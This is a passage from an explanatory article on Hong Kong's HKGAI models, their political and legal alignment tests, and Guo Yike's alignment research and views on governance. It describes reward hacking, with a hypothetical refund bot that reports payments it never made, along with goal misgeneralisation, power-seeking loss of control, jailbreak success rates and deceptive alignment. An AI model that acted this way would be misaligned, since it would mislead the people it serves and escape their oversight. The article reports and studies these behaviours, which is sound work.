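If the corrected answer scores 2 and the original scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer the correction. With scores of 4 and 1, the chance rises to 95%. Training pushes the scores apart until they match the choices in the data.

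The language model was next trained to write answers that score well. It might have learned odd phrases that the reward model scored highly but people didn't like, so HKGAI subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If the penalty were half a point per unit of drift, a version that earned 3 points but drifted by 4 units would end up with 1 point. Training would favour a version that earned 2 points and drifted by 1 unit, because it would end up with 1.5.

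V1 uses retrieval to answer questions that training can't cover, such as when the next bus is coming. Software identifies what the user wants, searches databases or the web, and gives the model the results before it answers. Another step checks the answer against HKGAI's safety rules.

### From civil servants to the public

The government's document assistant, HKPilot (港文通), drafts, translates and summarises text. Xie reports that more than 70 departments have it. The legislator's question of April 2025 already gave the same number, so the figure is little indication of growth since then. Han and colleagues report that around 20,000 officers were using HKGAI's applications in July 2025.

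The Hong Kong government told the legislator that it had no information on whether the tool had lowered costs or improved efficiency. It was still inviting departments to join the pilot, partly because their use helped HKGAI improve the model. Demand will probably grow anyway, since the city's chief executive promised in September 2025 to bring AI into at least 200 administrative procedures by the end of 2027.

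HKChat (港話通), a free app that answers in Cantonese, Mandarin and English, became available to the public in November 2025. Its App Store page, *港話通 HKChat*, lists help with tenancy disputes, employment problems and refunds for online shopping, along with bus times and financial news. Before the release, a video that spread from mid-September seemed to show the government's new chatbot speaking Cantonese with a heavy accent. Fact-checkers at Annie Lab found that the program was ByteDance's Doubao (*Video shows ByteDance’s Doubao, not HK government’s new AI chatbot*, 2025).

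HKChat gained about 90,000 users in its first week, according to The Star's *Hong Kong’s HKChat raises AI expectations as 90,000 users join app* (2025). The research firm Sensor Tower ranked it first among free apps in Apple's Hong Kong store that Sunday, which is outside evidence of interest. Xinhua later reported more than 500,000 registered users after 40 days. To reach that total, the app would have had to add over 12,000 users a day after the first week, up from the roughly 8,000 a day Guo had just reported. This is possible if word spread, but registrations also include people who tried the app once and never came back.

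Guo said users complained most about slow answers. HKChat may search several times before it replies, which improves accuracy but uses a lot of computing power. He told the South China Morning Post that Chinese chips were "equally expensive". HKGAI had no plans to charge the public, though it was considering selling companies access to the model. It was also working with Futu, a local brokerage, to add stock-market data.

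In June 2026 HKGAI released V3, a model based on DeepSeek V4 and designed to run on Chinese chips. According to Shen's *Hong Kong launches DeepSeek-based AI model designed to run on domestic chips*, HKGAI said V3 was more than ten times as efficient at compressing tokens, which shortens the text the model has to process and so speeds up its answers. HKGAI also said V3 could work by itself as an agent on a long task for almost a hundred times as long as before. Guo gave the example of a research report that took 28 hours in a single session. If that was the basis for the comparison, the older system would have lasted about 17 minutes. HKGAI offered no comparable figure for the quality of the report.

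### Tests of knowledge and politics

Most of the published test results for HKGAI's models come from HKGAI. On HKMMLU, an exam about Hong Kong that Guo's group helped write, V1 answered 81.4% of questions correctly, compared with 76.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, V1 scored 90.4%, compared with 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1, so the local training seems to have reduced its general knowledge very little.

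The paper is less reliable on legal safety. According to the text, V1 has the best average of any model on a test called SafeLawBench, but in the paper's table GPT-4o scores 80.3% and V1 80.0%.

The political tests need more careful reading. Han and colleagues wrote 300 sensitive questions and had people judge the answers of V1, ChatGPT and Kimi, a mainland Chinese chatbot. These are the results for questions about Hong Kong:

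| Model | "Safe" answers | Stock refusals | "Unsafe" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKGAI V1 | 79% | 4% | 17% |
| Kimi | 53% | 42% | 5% |
| ChatGPT | 10.7% | 0.6% | 88.7% |

A "safe" answer had to be ethical, neutral and compliant with the laws of both mainland China and Hong Kong, and an answer could count as "unsafe" for being controversial. An accurate account of a protest or a crackdown might fail on either ground, so ChatGPT's 88.7% is not an error rate. The test mainly shows that HKGAI succeeded in training V1 to stay within limits that ChatGPT's makers had never set.

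When testers used prompts designed to trick the models into breaking their rules, V1 gave unsafe answers 16.5% of the time, about twice as often as ChatGPT. Han and colleagues suggest that their alignment work may have created new weaknesses. They also concede that their annotators may not represent the full range of opinion in Hong Kong.

In a second test, of 100 questions on subjects such as social movements and freedom of expression, DeepSeek-V3 refused to answer 56%. V1 refused 13%, and none when it could retrieve documents. HKGAI's evaluators judged every answer from the version with retrieval to be accurate, culturally sensitive and unbiased. A perfect score on such contested subjects is hard to believe, and others can't check it because the paper doesn't include the questions or answers.

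Journalists have tested similar products. In July 2024, the Associated Press found that SenseChat, a Cantonese chatbot from the Chinese company SenseTime, could not answer politically sensitive questions, including one about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, ABC News reported. In January 2025, Hong Kong Free Press asked DeepSeek about the 2019 protests and Taiwan and found that its answers echoed Beijing's position, according to Global Voices' *Let's talk about something else* (2025).

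Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of HKChat. Before its release, the government promised to check its cybersecurity and stability, including through audits by outside experts, but did not mention checking its political answers. The DeepSeek result is a reason to test HKChat too, but HKChat may answer differently because HKGAI retrained the whole model and added its own search and safety steps.

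## Alignment research and views on AI governance

HKGAI's effort to fit a model to Hong Kong is part of AI alignment, a wider field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Guo co-wrote *AI Alignment*, a long introduction to the field, with Ji, Qiu and colleagues. A group at Peking University led the work and first published it in October 2023.

The survey gives alignment four objectives. A robust system keeps working in situations its makers did not expect. An interpretable system lets people find out how it reached a decision, and a controllable one lets them redirect it or switch it off. An ethical system respects the norms of the society it operates in.

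Ji and colleagues divide the work towards these objectives into forward alignment, which is training, and backward alignment, which is testing and governance. The results of backward alignment change what the next round of training has to achieve.

To see how the halves fit together, suppose an online shop trains a program to settle refund claims. In forward alignment, staff compare pairs of the program's decisions, and training rewards decisions like the ones they prefer. If 95 of every 100 claims in the training data are honest, a program that checks each claim against the shop's records and one that pays every claim will agree on those 95, so staff could easily miss the difference. Later the shop recalls a faulty kettle and receives 1,000 claims in a day, 400 of them from people who never bought one. The program that pays every claim pays all 400. The survey calls this goal misgeneralisation,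 meaning that the program keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that only resembled the intended one during training.

A related failure is reward hacking, in which a program exploits a flaw in how people score it. If staff judge only the messages customers receive, the program may learn to write "your refund is on its way" without sending any money.

In backward alignment, testers could stage a mock recall with false claims, while engineers examine whether the program uses the purchase records at all. The shop could also require a manager's approval for large payments and let an outside auditor read the logs. If the mock recall exposes the problem, paying only claims with a matching purchase becomes a requirement for the next round of training. The survey includes governance in this cycle because tests can't reproduce everything that happens in real use.

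### Loss of control

The survey treats the loss of human control over AI as a serious possibility. It argues that people could lose control of humanity's future by building superintelligent systems that pursue large-scale goals in conflict with human intentions. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power or influence, so a system might seek these things even if nobody designed it to.

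Ji and colleagues call some of the mechanisms speculative. They also cite two 2022 surveys of researchers. In one, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect on humanity. In the other, 36% of natural language processing researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war this century. Ji and colleagues warn that such answers may depend on the wording of the questions.

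On international governance, it describes the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Its open problems include coordination between countries and whether developers should release highly capable models for anyone to use. Guo has a stake in the second question, since HKGAI could not have built V1 as it did if DeepSeek had kept its model private.

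Alignment research of this kind mostly does not address misuse. A military drone that obeys its operators perfectly is controllable but can still be misused, so this research would not settle the concerns about Guo's agreement with JARI.

Guo is 23rd of the 24 authors in the February 2024 version. Four Peking University researchers share first authorship, and Yaodong Yang, also of Peking University, is the corresponding author. Senior academics often appear near the end of author lists, whether they contributed ideas, staff or advice. Guo's authorship shows that he was willing to support a paper that presents loss of control as a serious risk, but it is weak evidence that he wrote those passages or would estimate the risk the same way.

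### Training for safety and testing against the law

Guo continued to work with the Peking University group. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents their method for models that read pictures as well as text. Pictures create an extra risk. On the group's test prompts, the Chinese model Qwen2-VL gave unsafe answers 3.6% of the time when given only the text and 27.6% when given the picture too.

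Training often relies on a single judgement of which answer is better, which mixes up helpfulness and safety. A refusal is safe but useless. The group therefore collected separate ratings for the two qualities, using answers to about 32,000 prompts. It then trained the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm under a limit. In simplified form, each answer earns

score = helpfulness − λ × (harm − limit)

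where λ (lambda) sets the price of harm. Suppose someone sends a photo of a fuse box and asks how to bypass a fuse, and the limit is 1. With invented ratings, the scores are:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Safe advice with a warning | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

The dangerous answer scores highest when λ, the penalty weight on harm, is low, and the refusal scores highest when λ is very high. Training raises λ while the model's answers are too harmful and lowers it when they are well within the harm limit, which pushes the model towards useful answers between these extremes.

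The method improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%, so the model did not become safer merely by refusing more. But the group used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label answers as unsafe in its attack tests, so those results partly depend on how that model classifies answers. The group also built a filter alongside the method, but even the filter's better version wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless content.

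Guo had a larger part in *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper describing a safety test based on law. He and Sirui Han, a colleague at HKUST, are its corresponding authors. *SafeLawBench* argues that researchers who write safety tests choose the categories of harm subjectively, whereas laws state which behaviour is acceptable and the consequences of breaking the rules.

The team collected public legal material and used language models to turn it into multiple-choice questions. For example, a question might be whether a landlord may cut off the water to force a tenant out. The test has 24,860 multiple-choice questions and 1,106 open ones. On the multiple-choice part, 20 models averaged 68.8%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.5%. Those models are now well out of date. Asking a model the same question several times and taking its most common answer improved the average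 score of 18 of the 20.

These scores measure knowledge of the law better than they measure safety. A model can recognize that a fraud is illegal and still help someone commit it. The questions also contain errors. The team checked a sample of 200 questions from each model that had written them and found that 89.8% were correct. If that rate is typical, about one question in ten is faulty, and the 0.2-point gap between Claude and GPT-4o means very little.

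The test relies heavily on the laws of mainland China and Hong Kong, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Using the law removes some of the researchers' discretion, but they still have to decide which laws matter most. Their ranking of risks puts national security in the most urgent category, with domestic violence and stalking, and places privacy and legal rights two levels lower.

### Two meanings of alignment

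The survey's definition of alignment covers two different aims. One is to keep AI under human control, so that it does what people intend, doesn't deceive them and lets them stop it. The other is to make AI fit the laws and culture of a particular place. A model could achieve one without the other. For example, a chatbot that follows Hong Kong's customs might still lie about its own reasoning, and an honest, obedient chatbot might give a Hong Kong tenant advice based on English law.

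Guo is credited on work that uses both meanings of alignment. In research on human control, *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to check their own reasoning for deception and reported 43.8% less deceptive behaviour on average. Guo also sat on the 11-member senior advisory panel for *AI Deception* (2025), a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues. In his own centre's paper on V1, Han and colleagues use the local meaning, describing value alignment as matching a system to the "values, ethics, and societal norms of its creators and users".

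| Work | Guo's role | Main meaning of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Alignment* | 23rd of 24 authors | Both, with much on human control |
| *Safe RLHF-V* | 15th of 16 authors | Following human intentions without causing harm |
| *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment* | 10th of 11 authors | Human control |
| *AI Deception* | Senior adviser | Human control |
| *SafeLawBench* | Joint corresponding author | Local law |
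| *HKGAI-V1* | Corresponding author | Local law and culture |

Guo fairly clearly leads the research on law and culture and has a supporting role in the research on human control, judging by author order, which is only a rough guide to each person's contribution.

HKGAI took the method behind HKValue-Aligner, its answer-correcting model, from earlier work by the Peking University group. Han and colleagues introduce it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, in which a weaker model's corrections guide a stronger one. The same training procedure can make a model more honest, using corrections that remove falsehoods, or adapt it to Hong Kong, using corrections that replace mainland law with Hong Kong law.

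HKGAI's safety scores also mix the aims. One of its tests covers 29 kinds of risk, 14 general and 15 specific to the region. V1 scored 88.95 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.41, but readers cannot tell from a single total how much of V1's lead came from avoiding ordinary harm and how much from following local rules.

Guo helped write another test, which compares models' answers with values expressed in five countries. V1 scored above 0.92 for every country when choosing between given answers, but only 0.514 for China and 0.509 for Britain when writing its own. This suggests that the model is much better at recognising a society's views than at expressing them.

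### Guo on risk and sovereign AI

Guo's public statements mostly concern what alignment means locally. In his 2020 interview for Academia Europaea, he remarked that China and Europe approach AI ethics differently and can learn from each other. On a Hong Kong talk show, apparently in early 2023, when ChatGPT was new, he addressed fears that AI was getting out of control. The Standard reported his view that AI was a good thing, not an evil one, and that human and machine intelligence would come to "communicate, appreciate and enjoy each other". In the newspaper's account, he did not estimate the chance of a disaster or propose regulation. His comments were much more optimistic than the survey, but a light-hearted talk show is weak evidence of his considered position.

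His main theme since then has been sovereign AI, meaning models, computing power and data that a government or territory controls. He made the case for it on 16 January 2026 at an event in the Hong Kong Science Park, according to GMT8 Press (2026), a small site for business news. He said sovereign AI also included governance and public services, and he described it as part of a city's digital infrastructure. He argued that Hong Kong suited early trials because it was small but had a sound legal system, several languages and a mature government.

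Guo also said HKGAI had built its computing platforms and "self-trained" models from scratch. That overstates how much of the models HKGAI built itself. Han and colleagues define a sovereign model as one that a nation or region builds, trains and runs independently, and they concede that DeepSeek's original training determined V1's core abilities and biases. They eventually want to build a Hong Kong model from scratch, but V3 still starts from a DeepSeek model.

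Partial independence is still valuable. A foreign company can close its online service to Hong Kong, but it can't withdraw a model that already runs on Hong Kong's own machines. HKGAI's plans for local data would also increase the city's control. Under one proposal, a hospital's computers would calculate how the model should change based on patient records and send HKGAI only those changes, so the records would never leave the hospital.

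At the January event Guo said HKGAI was studying the identity, transactions and governance of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people rather than only answer questions. For example, if an agent books a HK$5,000 flight, the airline needs to know whose agent it is, whether that person authorised the payment, and who is liable if the agent chooses the wrong date. HKGAI was exploring "Web3" systems for this, which generally keep records on a blockchain. These records could show who authorised a payment, but it would still take a court or a law to settle who pays for a mistake. Of Guo's recent themes, this is the closest to human control of AI, because people can hold an agent's owner responsible only if they can identify the agent.

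### Taking the method abroad

In October 2026 Guo presented Hong Kong as a testing ground for other people's models too. He told Xie that the city's AI governance and laws were fully in line with international practice under "one country, two systems", the arrangement that gives Hong Kong its own legal system within China. He said developers could therefore use the city to adapt models to local conditions, check that they comply with the law and align them with cultural values, with lower trial-and-error costs.

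The argument is stronger for some of these jobs than for others. Hong Kong is a good place to test whether a Chinese model can work in English and under a common-law system. But countries regulate AI differently, so there is no single international practice to match, and success in Hong Kong would be little evidence that a model suits Indonesia or Vietnam. HKGAI's procedure should be easier to use elsewhere than its results, because another country could write its own questions, recruit its own annotators and train its own correcting model.

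At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, HKGAI announced a plan to take its models overseas. With mainland companies, it is offering a service to the countries of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. Guo said HKGAI could help Chinese AI become established around the world, and Xie reports that the team wants to help countries of the Global South develop their own AI research. Shen describes the aim more commercially, as selling HKGAI's products and exporting Chinese AI.

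These aims can conflict. The service's name, 词元出海, roughly means "tokens go overseas", which suggests customers will pay for a model's output by the token. A country that buys AI this way depends on its supplier, much as Hong Kong once depended on American companies. It would gain more independence if HKGAI handed over a model and trained local engineers to change it. Xie names no customers or terms, so it is too early to tell which kind of help HKGAI will mostly provide.

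### Official roles in AI governance

*GUO Yike*, a profile on the website of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists Guo among the institute's chief scientists, along with Stuart Russell, a leading British researcher on keeping AI under human control. The profile gives no start date or duties, so it shows little beyond an affiliation.

HKGAI's role in Hong Kong's own rules is better documented. According to the Hong Kong government, the city's Digital Policy Office commissioned HKGAI to study generative AI and suggest suitable codes, then published a guideline on 15 April 2025. The preamble to a revised version, the Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (2025), also credits the centre with helping with the research and drafting. Han and colleagues go further and write that "we have already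 published a guideline", which blurs the difference between advising the government and issuing its policy.

The guideline deals with everyday risks such as leaked data, biased models and wrong answers, and sets out the responsibilities of developers, service providers and users. The Standard's *Government unveils guideline on generative AI* reports that the office wanted a governance framework with local characteristics, which is close to Guo's approach.

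A weakness of the arrangement is that HKGAI helped write guidance for developers while developing a model that the government uses. Its engineers probably understood the technical risks better than most officials did, which is a good reason to consult them, but also a reason for someone else to check whether HKGAI follows the guidance.

### Who decides what local values are

The main objection to aligning AI with local values is that local people disagree about them. A single reward model may struggle to represent a diverse society, according to the survey that Guo co-signed. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. HKGAI's scoring formula would put A about 0.4 points ahead, and training would then push the model towards A for everyone, so the minority's preference could largely disappear from the model's answers.

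Using the law as the standard creates a different problem, because governments make the law. Under the legal standard in HKGAI's test of sensitive questions, an accurate answer could still count as "unsafe". The two meanings of alignment can then conflict, since a user may want an accurate answer more than a compliant one.

Guo and his co-authors can reasonably reply that no model is free of values, and that one made in California reflects the choices of its makers and annotators there. Han and colleagues worry that people may adopt behaviour from models built under foreign political and ethical systems. Laws are at least public, and Cao and colleagues argue that they express principles a society has established over generations. For the next version of the model, Han and colleagues planned an independent oversight board and a written "constitution" drawing on the Basic Law (Hong Kong's constitutional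 document), court precedents and social norms.

The reply works well for tenancy, employment and consumer rights, where a Hong Kong user needs Hong Kong law. It is much weaker on politics, because people often dispute the law itself, and a constitution drawn from that law would carry the dispute into the model. An oversight board could help if its members included critics of the government and it published its decisions. The July 2025 plan promised "diverse local stakeholders" but did not specify who would choose them.
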